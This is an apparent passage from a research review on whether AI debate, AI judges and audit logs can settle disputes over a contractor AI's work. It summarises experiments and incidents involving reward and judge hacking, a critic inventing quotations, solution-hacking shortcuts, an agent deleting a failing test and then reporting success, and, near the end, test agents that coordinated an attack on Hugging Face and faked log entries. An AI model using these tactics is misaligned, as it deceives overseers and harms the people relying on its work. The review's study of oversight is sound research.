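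Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold the true or the false general belief, to imitate people with prior opinions. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4's rulings further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with the true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief instead rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. The instructions may have been confusing, because each model had both to respond from its assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

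Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority with the right answer gave it up 16.5 per cent of the time, while those with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6 per cent of the time. When the panel mixed different models with different personas, these rates were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Parties who want AI arbitrators should therefore avoid a panel of copies of one model.

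Most of the larger AI judges were more accurate before any debate than the human judges were after one. For general-knowledge questions, asking a good model directly would have worked better than having people judge a debate. Asking a model directly can't settle a dispute over private work, because whether the contractor AI opened module 617 isn't in any model's training data.

### Human experts with opposite incentives

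Legal scholars have argued for more than a century about whether opposing experts help juries. *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) tested this on 324 people taking undergraduate classes, using maths problems from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Two participants drawn at random saw the correct answer to each problem and acted as the experts. One earned 50 cents for every juror who answered correctly, and the other earned the same for every juror who answered wrongly. The jurors knew that one expert wanted to mislead them, but not which one. They had 60 seconds to answer, and won 50 cents if they were right or lost 50 cents if they were wrong.

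In the simplest version, each expert just named an answer. This helped jurors mainly when both experts named the same one, because the experts almost never lied together. Jurors who heard two true answers were 37 percentage points more likely to be right than the other jurors in this version. Those other jurors nearly always heard the experts contradict each other and learned little from them. A payment dispute normally reaches a judge because the parties disagree, so the judge would seldom benefit from such agreement.

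In the version closest to debate, the experts exchanged reasons, with up to three turns each, before jurors read the transcript. The expert who wanted jurors to succeed always told the truth and the other always lied, so the two always contradicted each other. The jurors' accuracy was still 44 points higher than that of people working alone, a far better result than in any of the story debates with human writers.

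Fines for lying also worked, even small ones. A fine of 1 dollar per lie raised the chance of a right answer by 51 points, even though a lie that fooled all 11 jurors in a typical session earned 5.50 dollars. A fine of 15 dollars raised it by 56 points. The experts became much more truthful under both fines. However, the experimenter knew the correct answers and caught every lie, which no court can do. In a more realistic version, the experts' statements were checked half the time, any false ones were replaced, and each lie caught was fined 1 dollar. That raised the chance of a right answer by 46 points, compared with only 23 for the same checks without a fine.

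*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) splits the results by the jurors' skill and by the difficulty of the problem. When the experts only named answers, jurors with below-average maths scores earned 7 cents a problem and the others earned 19 cents. When the experts exchanged reasons, the less skilled jurors earned 27 cents and the others 34 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. Hearing reasons therefore helped the less skilled jurors a great deal, which is encouraging for judges with no technical training.

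Difficulty was harder to overcome. The table shows estimated earnings per problem. A problem counts as difficult if fewer than half of the people working alone got it right. Some figures exceed the 50-cent maximum because they are statistical estimates.

| What the jurors heard | Easy problems | Difficult problems |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 29 cents | 2 cents |
| Each expert names an answer | 25 cents | 13 cents |
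| Experts also exchange reasons | 45 cents | 12 cents |
| Experts name answers and pay $1 for each lie | 44 cents | 36 cents |
| Experimenter checks answers half the time, with no fine | 50 cents | −9 cents |
| Experimenter checks every answer and charges $2 for a lie | 55 cents | 53 cents |

If jurors answered every question, 45 cents a problem means they were right 95 per cent of the time, and 12 cents means 62 per cent. On difficult problems, exchanging reasons was no better than naming answers. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that jurors could not follow the harder explanations, or that the experts merely accused each other of lying. Checking experts' statements only half the time, without a fine, left jurors worse off on difficult problems than having no experts, perhaps because they trusted statements that nobody had checked.

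*Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) compared one interested expert with two opposed ones. The 192 students played in groups of three for 30 rounds. Two members of each group, the senders, saw a number between −100 and 100, and the third had to guess whether it was negative ("red") or positive ("black"). One sender gained 800 points if the guess was black, and the other gained 800 if it was red. Senders could lie about the number, but they lost 25/3 points for each unit of exaggeration. In one version of the game only the sender who wanted black could report, and in the other both could.

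Adding the opponent made almost no difference to accuracy. Guesses were right 72.2 per cent of the time with one report and 74.0 per cent with two. With two reports, guesses were right 95 per cent of the time when both pointed to the same colour, but only 49 per cent when they pointed to different colours. Meanwhile, the average amount a group spent on lying rose from 86 to 182 points a round. Albertazzi and colleagues see this as partial support for an old criticism of adversarial trials, that the two sides spend heavily to influence the decision without making it more accurate.

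The rules made perfect decisions possible. If the guesser had accepted "black" only when the sender who wanted black reported at least 96, that sender could never have gained from a false claim. Turning a negative number into 96 means exaggerating by more than 96 units, and the penalty for that exceeds the 800 points at stake. In practice, guessers trusted much lower numbers, so when the true number was near zero, a small exaggeration carried a small penalty and often worked. A penalty in a contract has the same weakness if judges base their rulings on small exaggerations that cost the parties almost nothing.

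### Why some procedures worked better than others

The senders in the last experiment could not give reasons or evidence to help the listener choose between conflicting reports. The maths experts could explain their answers, and a juror who understood the explanation no longer needed to know which expert was honest. Quotations from a hidden text similarly help people who have no special knowledge. Debate seems to help most when the honest side can present something the judge can check.

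In a debate about supersonic flight in Carro and colleagues' experiment, the honest advocate pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976 and that American regulators had banned such flights in 1973. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that does not functionally exist. A judge who remembered Concorde could settle the matter at once, but the rules forbade looking it up, so other judges had to decide which advocate sounded more believable.

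In the two-turn story debates, though, judges could check the quotations against the story, and the arguments still didn't make them more accurate. Part of the reason may be that these judges were already right about three quarters of the time with the quotations alone, so they had less to gain than judges who start with no information. Carro and colleagues give a similar explanation for their AI judges, suggesting that debate helps most when it supplies missing information and less when it has to overturn a belief. Their human judges with low initial confidence gained about four points more than the confident ones, although the difference was not statistically significant.

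The AI advocates in Carro and colleagues' experiment faced no fines for false statements. The courtroom experiments suggest that adding a fine could matter as much as another round of argument, especially on difficult questions, where fines helped and reasons did not. A fine may not deter an AI advocate, but the contract could charge the party that put the advocate forward. Someone would also have to establish that a statement was false, so fines suit claims about log entries better than claims about how carefully the AI worked.

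### From quiz questions to a dispute about performance

The hidden-text experiments most resemble a dispute over the contractor AI's record. In such a dispute, the advocates have read the record and the judge has not, and a program can confirm that a quoted log entry matches the stored copy. The judge is also unlikely to have a firm opinion about whether module 617 was open for two seconds or two minutes. On questions like this, people may well do better than the 57.6 per cent in Carro and colleagues' main debate, if the log is accurate.

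The experiments are less like a dispute over whether the AI read the module carefully. Every quiz question had one right answer, which the experimenters knew, but experts may disagree about what counts as careful reading, and a true quotation from the log may not settle the question. The experiments are even less like a dispute over concealment, since none of them asked people to decide whether somebody had noticed a fact and deliberately left it out.

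Disputes that reach a hearing are also likely to be harder than average, because parties tend to settle the obvious ones, so accuracy on difficult problems is a better guide than average accuracy. After an exchange of reasons, jurors were about 62 per cent accurate on difficult maths problems, close to what Carro and colleagues found for people reading AI debates on unfamiliar science.

A real arbitrator would have some advantages over the people in these experiments, most of whom were online workers or students playing for small sums. An arbitrator deciding a dispute over 100,000 dollars could take days instead of minutes, open the files, question both sides and call an independent expert. It isn't clear how much the extra time would help. In their pilot tests, Parrish and colleagues varied the time limit between 60 and 120 seconds and found virtually no difference in accuracy, but that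 range is far too narrow to infer much about a hearing that lasts several days.

The advocates in a real dispute might also be harder to judge. Carro and colleagues had to require each copy of Claude Opus 4.5 to keep to its assigned position, because its training to be truthful might otherwise have led the two sides to converge. Neither copy had been trained to win debates. A company that regularly defends its contractor AI in payment disputes would have good reason to train an advocate to win them.

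## When the advocates are more capable than the judge

An advocate trained to win payment disputes would probably also know more about software than the judge. Its arguments could be harder to judge than those in the quiz experiments, both because of this *capability gap* (how much more skilled the advocates are than the judge on the disputed matter) and because training may teach an advocate the judge's predictable mistakes. Winning by exploiting those mistakes rather than by being right is called *judge hacking*.

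### Accuracy as the gap widens

In 2025, Engels and colleagues studied the gap in capability with four games in which a weaker AI system oversees a stronger one: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a war game. They measured skill in *Elo* points, the scale used to rank chess players, on which a player 400 points ahead is expected to score about 91 per cent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that, for the same gap in skill, the overseer succeeded more often in debate than in the other games. But in every game, the overseer succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

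Elasky and colleagues' own experiments show that a wide gap can also help. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. One AI system, the *proposer*, answered a problem and defended its answer. A *critic* said whether it agreed and argued its case, so neither system had to defend an answer it had not chosen. A weaker AI judge then decided whether the proposer's answer was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued alone.

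The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot do well by accepting every answer.

| Advocates | Judge | Solved alone by the advocates' model | Solved alone by the judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
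| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The last two changes could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks what the critic says. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges in those pairings also checked far fewer claims once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its objections instead. Since both conditions failed together, and in only two pairings, the experiment cannot show which matters more.

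These findings are compatible with the decline that Engels and colleagues measured. In those games, the stronger system is the suspect, so its extra skill works against the overseer. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study could give their own assessments and were not trained to win, so a more skilled critic gave the judge better information.

Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected hardly changed. In a payment dispute, this would mean fewer missed breaches without more false findings of breach. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

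The parties to a software contract could test for these conditions before a hearing by planting flaws in sample modules and comparing how often the buyer's advocate and the judge find them. If the judge finds the flaws as often as the advocate does, a debate is unlikely to be worth holding.

*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports an experiment that varied the judge but kept the advocates the same. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented continents, with one copy defending a wrong answer. The advocates had descriptions of the continents, but the judge did not. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Either judge could ask a fact-checker a few factual questions. The fact-checker was a further copy of the 70B model and had the descriptions. The table shows how often the dishonest advocate won.

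| Questions allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

With no questions allowed, the smaller judge was wrong nearly ten times as often as the larger one. Some of that difference may be due to the smaller model's general weakness rather than the gap in capability between it and the advocates. The figure for 20 questions comes from 39 debates, and the others come from 318 each. None of those 39 debates ended in a dishonest win, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent.

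More surprisingly, a few fact checks made both judges worse. About 60 per cent of the larger judge's new errors occurred because the fact-checker rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest advocate. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and did not mention any dispute, but the fact-checker answered "no" instead of "not addressed". About 80 per cent of the smaller judge's new errors occurred because it checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest advocate and took the confirmation as support for that advocate's whole case.

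A judge in the software dispute could make the same mistake. Suppose the contractor AI's advocate mentions that the AI ran the full set of tests at 14:05, and the judge finds the entry in the log. The entry is genuine but irrelevant to whether the AI read module 617. A judge with time for only a few checks should ask both sides which entry would settle that question, and check that one.

### Training advocates to win

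None of those advocates had practised against the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied what happens when advocates do. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a system using an AI judge's scores of its answers. Its main weakness is *reward hacking*, in which the system learns to score well without doing the task well.

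At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues had one model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family play two roles on competition-style maths problems. It wrote a solution as the *generator*, then argued that the solution was wrong as the *critic*. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right, and this judge stayed the same throughout training. It voted eight times on each solution, and each role scored the share of votes in its favour, so six votes for the generator gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

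Without a critic, the generator soon learned to fool the judge, and its score kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began adding comments to its solutions, written as if by the judge or a critic. Within the first 30 per cent of training, it was doing this about 90 per cent of the time. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 per cent without one. Training on the known answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the known answers, though this was a gain of only two points. The critic mattered more after the peak, when it kept accuracy near its highest level and the judge's verdicts about as reliable as before. Without a critic, both declined. Someone training a system on work with no known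 answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so cannot simply stop there.

The critic did not stay honest. Its usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and it behaved the same way when instructed to attack. Some of its objections pointed to steps the generator really had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. A buyer's advocate rewarded only for winning would probably also learn to ignore an instruction to concede.

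Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it ruled and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic started to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the question. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable, and the generator became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but their critics had not been trained to win, so they made fewer false accusations for a rebuttal to correct.

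In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too reluctant to change its mind. An honest advocate may therefore find the skipped module and still lose because it can't persuade the judge.

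Persuasive tricks also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while each maths problem needs its own solution. A company that learns to fool a particular AI arbitrator in one dispute could therefore use the same method in later ones. This is a reason not to tell the parties in advance which model will judge their case.

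Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result from a similar design. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge hacking grew worse. The model in that study, Qwen3-30B, could already solve most of the maths problems, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and their training adjusted all of the model's parameters.

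The difficulty of the problems may matter most here. As a generator approaches perfect accuracy, which happens sooner on easy problems, its critic has fewer real errors to find and can score only by inventing some. The same could happen in contract disputes. If most contractor AIs perform honestly, a buyer's advocate trained on many disputes will often have no real breach to point to.

The two studies also have more in common than their conclusions suggest. In Kenton and colleagues' early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, until they limited it to 150 words. They think training for debate probably leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

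### Persuading people

Long arguments sway both people and AI judges. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, the participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with the shift after a chat about something unrelated.

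| Persuader | Shift |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems (average of the first two studies) | 13.9 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After the AI beat them, coaching let them practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost to it.

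The AI lost its advantage over the coached group only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write and respond at roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the number of factual claims the AI made in a conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups of persuaders in these two studies, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved.

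False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied (0.05, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is perfect). This is worrying for a judge who must choose which advocate to believe without checking their claims.

The experiment does not show how often an AI advocate could persuade a judge to rule wrongly, because most of the topics were matters of opinion and each persuader worked without an opponent. An opponent could point out false claims, but a human lawyer writing at the debaters' pace could not answer 37 claims in one exchange and would have to guess which ones the judge had believed.

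The AI's influence also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again, typically ten months later. An arbitrator who rules immediately after reading an AI advocate's argument would probably rule when its influence is strongest.

### How much a better advocate sways AI judges

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), Suttle and Lillis gave AI judges 15 appeals that had divided the original judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models of differing persuasive skill wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Twenty AI judges then decided the cases after reading one argument for each side. Some of these judges were versions of the same model with more or less reasoning.

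Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so if the judges had considered only the merits of the cases, each advocate would have won about half the time. In fact, the more persuasive advocate in a pair won 58 to 70 per cent of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63 to 90 per cent of the time.

Judges are supposed to respond to good arguments, so some of this influence may be legitimate. But the AI judges' preferences did not closely match those of lawyers. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100, little better than chance. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither graduate ranked it last.

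A judge may also seem independent because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was among the judges least affected by which advocate it heard. But when Suttle and Lillis gave it one argument against its original ruling, it changed the ruling 82 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 7 to 11 per cent of the time, depending on its reasoning setting. Anyone choosing an AI arbitrator would need to test both how much the choice of advocate affects its rulings and how often one opposing argument changes them.

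The cases had no agreed right answer, so the results measure how much an advocate influenced the judges, not how often the judges were wrong. In the software dispute, an advocate probably has less influence on the judge's decision about whether the contractor AI opened module 617 than on the decision about whether it read the module "carefully".

### Errors that a stronger advocate can predict

The theorems behind debate assume that people answer the small questions correctly on average. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, says that both the institute's safety case for debate and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point. Debate is a shorter substitute for asking people a long series of questions, so if they would answer a crucial one wrongly, a debate that imitated the series perfectly would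 repeat the mistake.

A capable advocate can make such a mistake more likely. If an expert would answer 1 per cent of the 3,072 small questions about the software review wrongly, a question chosen at random carries only a 1 per cent risk of error. But the tree would contain about 31 questions that the expert would get wrong, and an advocate that can predict which ones they are could steer the dispute towards one. *Confirmation bias* warns that the biases of human evaluators can produce systematic errors, so people's errors may be quite predictable.

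Researchers disagree about whether anyone can supervise AI systems far more capable than people. In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of efforts to build such systems, debated Geoffrey Irving at the ILIAD III conference. Irving co-invented AI safety debate and is chief scientist of the organisation Resolution. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that current human institutions, and anything close to them, cannot achieve *superalignment*, which means making such systems reliably pursue what people intend. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

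The best argument for pessimism about judging disputes is that a judge's weaknesses stay the same while advocates get better at finding them. Experiments can measure the damage only on questions with known answers, and success there does not guarantee success on questions that nobody can check. Bluffing worked on Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, which is consistent with this argument.

The best argument for optimism is that a capable advocate faces an equally capable opponent with every reason to expose its tricks, so the judge gets better help as the advocates become more capable. Kenton and colleagues give a similar reason for expecting debate to keep working as models improve, and the benefit of letting the generator reply supports them. But the evidence is incomplete. Irving acknowledges in an online comment that later oversight experiments have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated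 arguments, whose errors neither side can locate. He hopes for more experiments with people and for sets of questions designed to expose the problem.

Deciding a payment dispute requires only that the judge can reliably settle the last small question and that the rules keep the stronger advocate from winning before the argument reaches that question. The procedure does not have to work for systems of unlimited ability.

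### Rules for an uneven hearing

Limits on length have the most direct support. Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and got similar peak accuracy with each limit. At 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate. But even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error, for example, to show why a two-second visit to module 617 matters when module 212 looks almost identical.

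Hackenburg and colleagues limited length and speed together, so their experiment cannot show which limit removed the AI's advantage. In written proceedings a judge can read as slowly as necessary, so limiting length is more useful. Limiting the number of claims may work better than limiting words, because the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion in their results. A contract could allow each side ten numbered claims, each tied to a log entry that the judge can open. Each side would still have room to explain a difficult point, but neither study tested such a rule.

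An AI judge can also decide the same case twice, with the order of the arguments reversed the second time. Suttle and Lillis did this for the debates between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. The reversal changed the result in 11 per cent of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58 per cent for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, compared with about half if each ruling had been a coin toss.

Some of these changes are probably random. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro with more reasoning gave its usual answer to a case 92 per cent of the time. Two runs of a judge that consistent would disagree up to 15 per cent of the time, which could explain why reversing the order changed 11 per cent of its rulings. The same calculation gives at most 6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning, but reversing the order changed 18 per cent of its rulings, so the order probably affected them.

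If the two rulings differ, the contract could treat the case as undecided and apply the burden of proof. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this would happen in about one dispute in nine. The test would not correct a judge that favours the more skilful advocate in either order. A person cannot hear the same case afresh, but two human arbitrators could read the submissions in opposite orders.

A direct remedy for unequal skill is to give both parties similarly capable advocates. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, the advocate's identity typically mattered least when Claude Sonnet 4.5 faced Gemini 3 Pro, a similarly persuasive model. An escrow agent could give both parties copies of the same model, although the copies might collude more easily.

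Both sides need equal access to the record as well as equally capable models. Suttle and Lillis had two advocate models each argue against a copy of itself, and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the original appeal. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, with win rates from 51 to 68 per cent. Most of these differences were too small to be conclusive alone, but the same result in all eight combinations is unlikely to be chance. A contractor AI's advocate that has studied the logs for a week would have a similar advantage over a buyer's advocate that has had them for a day.

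Finally, a panel of different judges could make errors harder to exploit. Suppose three experts each answer 1 per cent of the 3,072 small questions wrongly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority would then be wrong on only about one question instead of 31. If all three make the same mistakes, the number stays at 31. Kenton and colleagues' judge voted eight times on every solution, and the generator still learned to fool it when there was no critic.

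Some evidence suggests that different AI models have different biases. In the reversed-order test, Mistral Small chose whichever party came second 65 per cent of the time, while Qwen3-8B with reasoning chose the first 58 per cent of the time. The side that made more arguments won 59 per cent of its cases before that Qwen model, but only 43 per cent before Gemini 3 Pro with less reasoning, so an advocate facing both could not win them over simply by adding arguments. Carro and colleagues also found that discussion helped a mixed panel of AI judges, but their advocates had not been trained to win. A better test would train an advocate against the whole panel and measure how long the panel stays accurate.

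## Proving that the work was done honestly

Most of the experiments described so far scored judges on whether they picked the right answer. Judging whether a contractor AI worked honestly is a different task. The finished work is weak evidence of honesty, because an AI can make a mistake despite working carefully or get the right result despite being careless.

### Right answers reached the wrong way

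*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies how often AI systems get a science or maths problem right without doing the work it asks for. The paper calls this *solution hacking*. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive prime numbers whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby odd numbers until it found six that fitted. The model's solution contained nothing false, but it skipped the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

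A buyer who only wanted the six primes would have no complaint. The shortcut matters when the method is part of what the buyer paid for, as in the software review. If the contractor AI searched all 1,024 modules for a few telltale patterns instead of examining them as agreed, every repair could still be genuine and every log entry true.

Looking for false steps is a poor way to find such shortcuts. Ren and colleagues ran a step-by-step checker on 226 correct solutions, about half of them shortcuts. It passed 14.7 per cent of the shortcuts and flagged 53 per cent of the honest solutions because of small mistakes. They put its precision (the share of flagged solutions that were shortcuts) at about 42 per cent. That figure fits a set where about three in ten solutions are shortcuts. If only one in ten were, the same error rates would give a precision of about 15 per cent.

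The same act can also be honest in one job and a shortcut in another. Two models each had to identify a metal salt, and both tried candidate compounds. One first worked out what the data required, then tried iron and ruled out the alternatives. The other recalled a thallium salt and checked it against a single figure, without testing two rival salts. A log that recorded only "tested a candidate" would be the same for both. The contract should therefore list the essential steps and the permitted substitutes, such as skipping a module that is identical to one already read.

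AI auditors can look for shortcuts directly, but they disagree about what counts as one. When three of them read the same 300 solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 26.4 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8 per cent and GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4 per cent. A contractor AI's chance of being accused could nearly double depending on the auditor. Ren and colleagues combined the three into a panel that decided by majority, with no model judging its own solutions. The panel agreed with human experts 75.4 per cent of the time. It flagged 17 per cent of the solutions that the experts considered honest and missed 39 per cent of the shortcuts.

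Some of the false alarms were honest errors that an auditor took for fabrication. In two other cases the problem was defective, and the model's attempts to cope with it looked suspicious. A contractor AI could face the same suspicion if the buyer's specification contradicts itself. The auditor also believed one model's false claim to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. A human expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23 × 23 × 1,867. Someone has to redo that part of the work to catch a false claim of this kind.

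Letting an AI system admit that it could not do the work properly reduces the problem. Ren and colleagues told models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to answer that they could not solve a problem rigorously. In the strictest version, the models also had to state a plan first and mark each key step as derived or guessed. Shortcuts fell from 22.3 to 6.9 per cent of solutions, while the share that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 per cent. The models declined to solve 22.5 per cent of the problems. A software contract could let the contractor AI report that it had not examined a module as agreed, with a lower payment for that module.

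False reports of success also occur in ordinary commercial work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software and found severe misreporting of success in about 2 per cent. One agent, asked to convert a set of tests, deleted a test that kept failing and then reported the tests converted. Its private reasoning mentioned the deletion. Two log entries would be almost enough for a judge to decide an allegation of concealment in this case, provided the log includes the reasoning. A log that shows no wrongdoing is weaker evidence, because an AI system may not write down everything that influences what it does.

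### Debate as a way to find sabotage

Experiments on detecting sabotage are closer to a contract dispute than the quiz experiments are, because a judge must decide whether someone deliberately spoiled a piece of work. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate helps an AI judge tell genuine AI safety research code from subtly sabotaged versions of it. People working unaided do poorly on this test. The AI judge did little or no better with debate than the same kind of judge did working alone.

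They had more success with a form of task decomposition in which many AI investigators worked in parallel, each looking for one narrowly defined kind of sabotage. The judge's AUROC was about 0.09 higher than that of a judge working alone, but this gain was within the noise, so it may be due to chance. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen sabotaged project gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A gain of 0.09 means putting about nine more pairs in every hundred in the right order.

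The work is unfinished, so it is weak evidence that debate cannot help, but it fits the finding of Elasky and colleagues that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right from wrong. An advocate has to find the sabotage before it can argue about it. If finding it is the hard part, further searching should help more than further argument.

In the software dispute, one investigator could compare early notes with the final report while another checks how long each file was open. But each investigator can raise a false alarm. If 20 investigators each wrongly accuse an honest contractor AI 5 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will do so 64 per cent of the time. Their findings should therefore start an argument about specific log entries. Debate may be more useful once both sides know which entries matter.

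AUROC also measures only how well a judge ranks projects, so a judge with a high AUROC must still choose the score at which a contractor loses its payment. The test gives the judge research code, but a judge in a contract dispute could also have the record of how the AI system produced the work.

### What the record has to contain

An investigation in 2026 showed how hard it can be to work from such a record. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they could learn in six days on OpenAI's premises.

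They had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis, which OpenAI provided free. That is four times the price of the software review, or roughly $300 a transcript. The logs for one module would probably be much shorter, but a buyer could still spend more searching them than the dispute is worth. The contract should cap the cost of the search and specify who pays.

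The agents wrongly believed that the test's scoring system would read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended method, so many also looked for ways to fake or delete entries. The investigators found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. These were all small experiments that were easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones.

A contract that pays for the method creates the same incentive. The agents made their false entries while they worked, so fingerprints would not have exposed those entries. The log should therefore come from a system that the contractor AI cannot alter.

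Completeness is easier to test. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random, looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one, and concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity. In the software dispute, an investigator could draw 100 entries from the file server's own log and look for them in the contractor AI's record. If 5 per cent of the entries were missing from the record, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them, but if only the entry for module 617 were missing, a sample of 100 modules would have about a 10 per cent chance of including it.

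The parties also need to agree before the work starts on what the log will contain, including the time of each action. OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times for a whole run but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. A log like that would not directly show that the contractor AI closed module 617 after two seconds.

Both sides also need the whole record. The METR team could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request data. At first it received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. OpenAI also set the date range and left out a later intrusion into its own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that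 OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day. The investigators had not seen it beforehand, and their remit did not include checking it.

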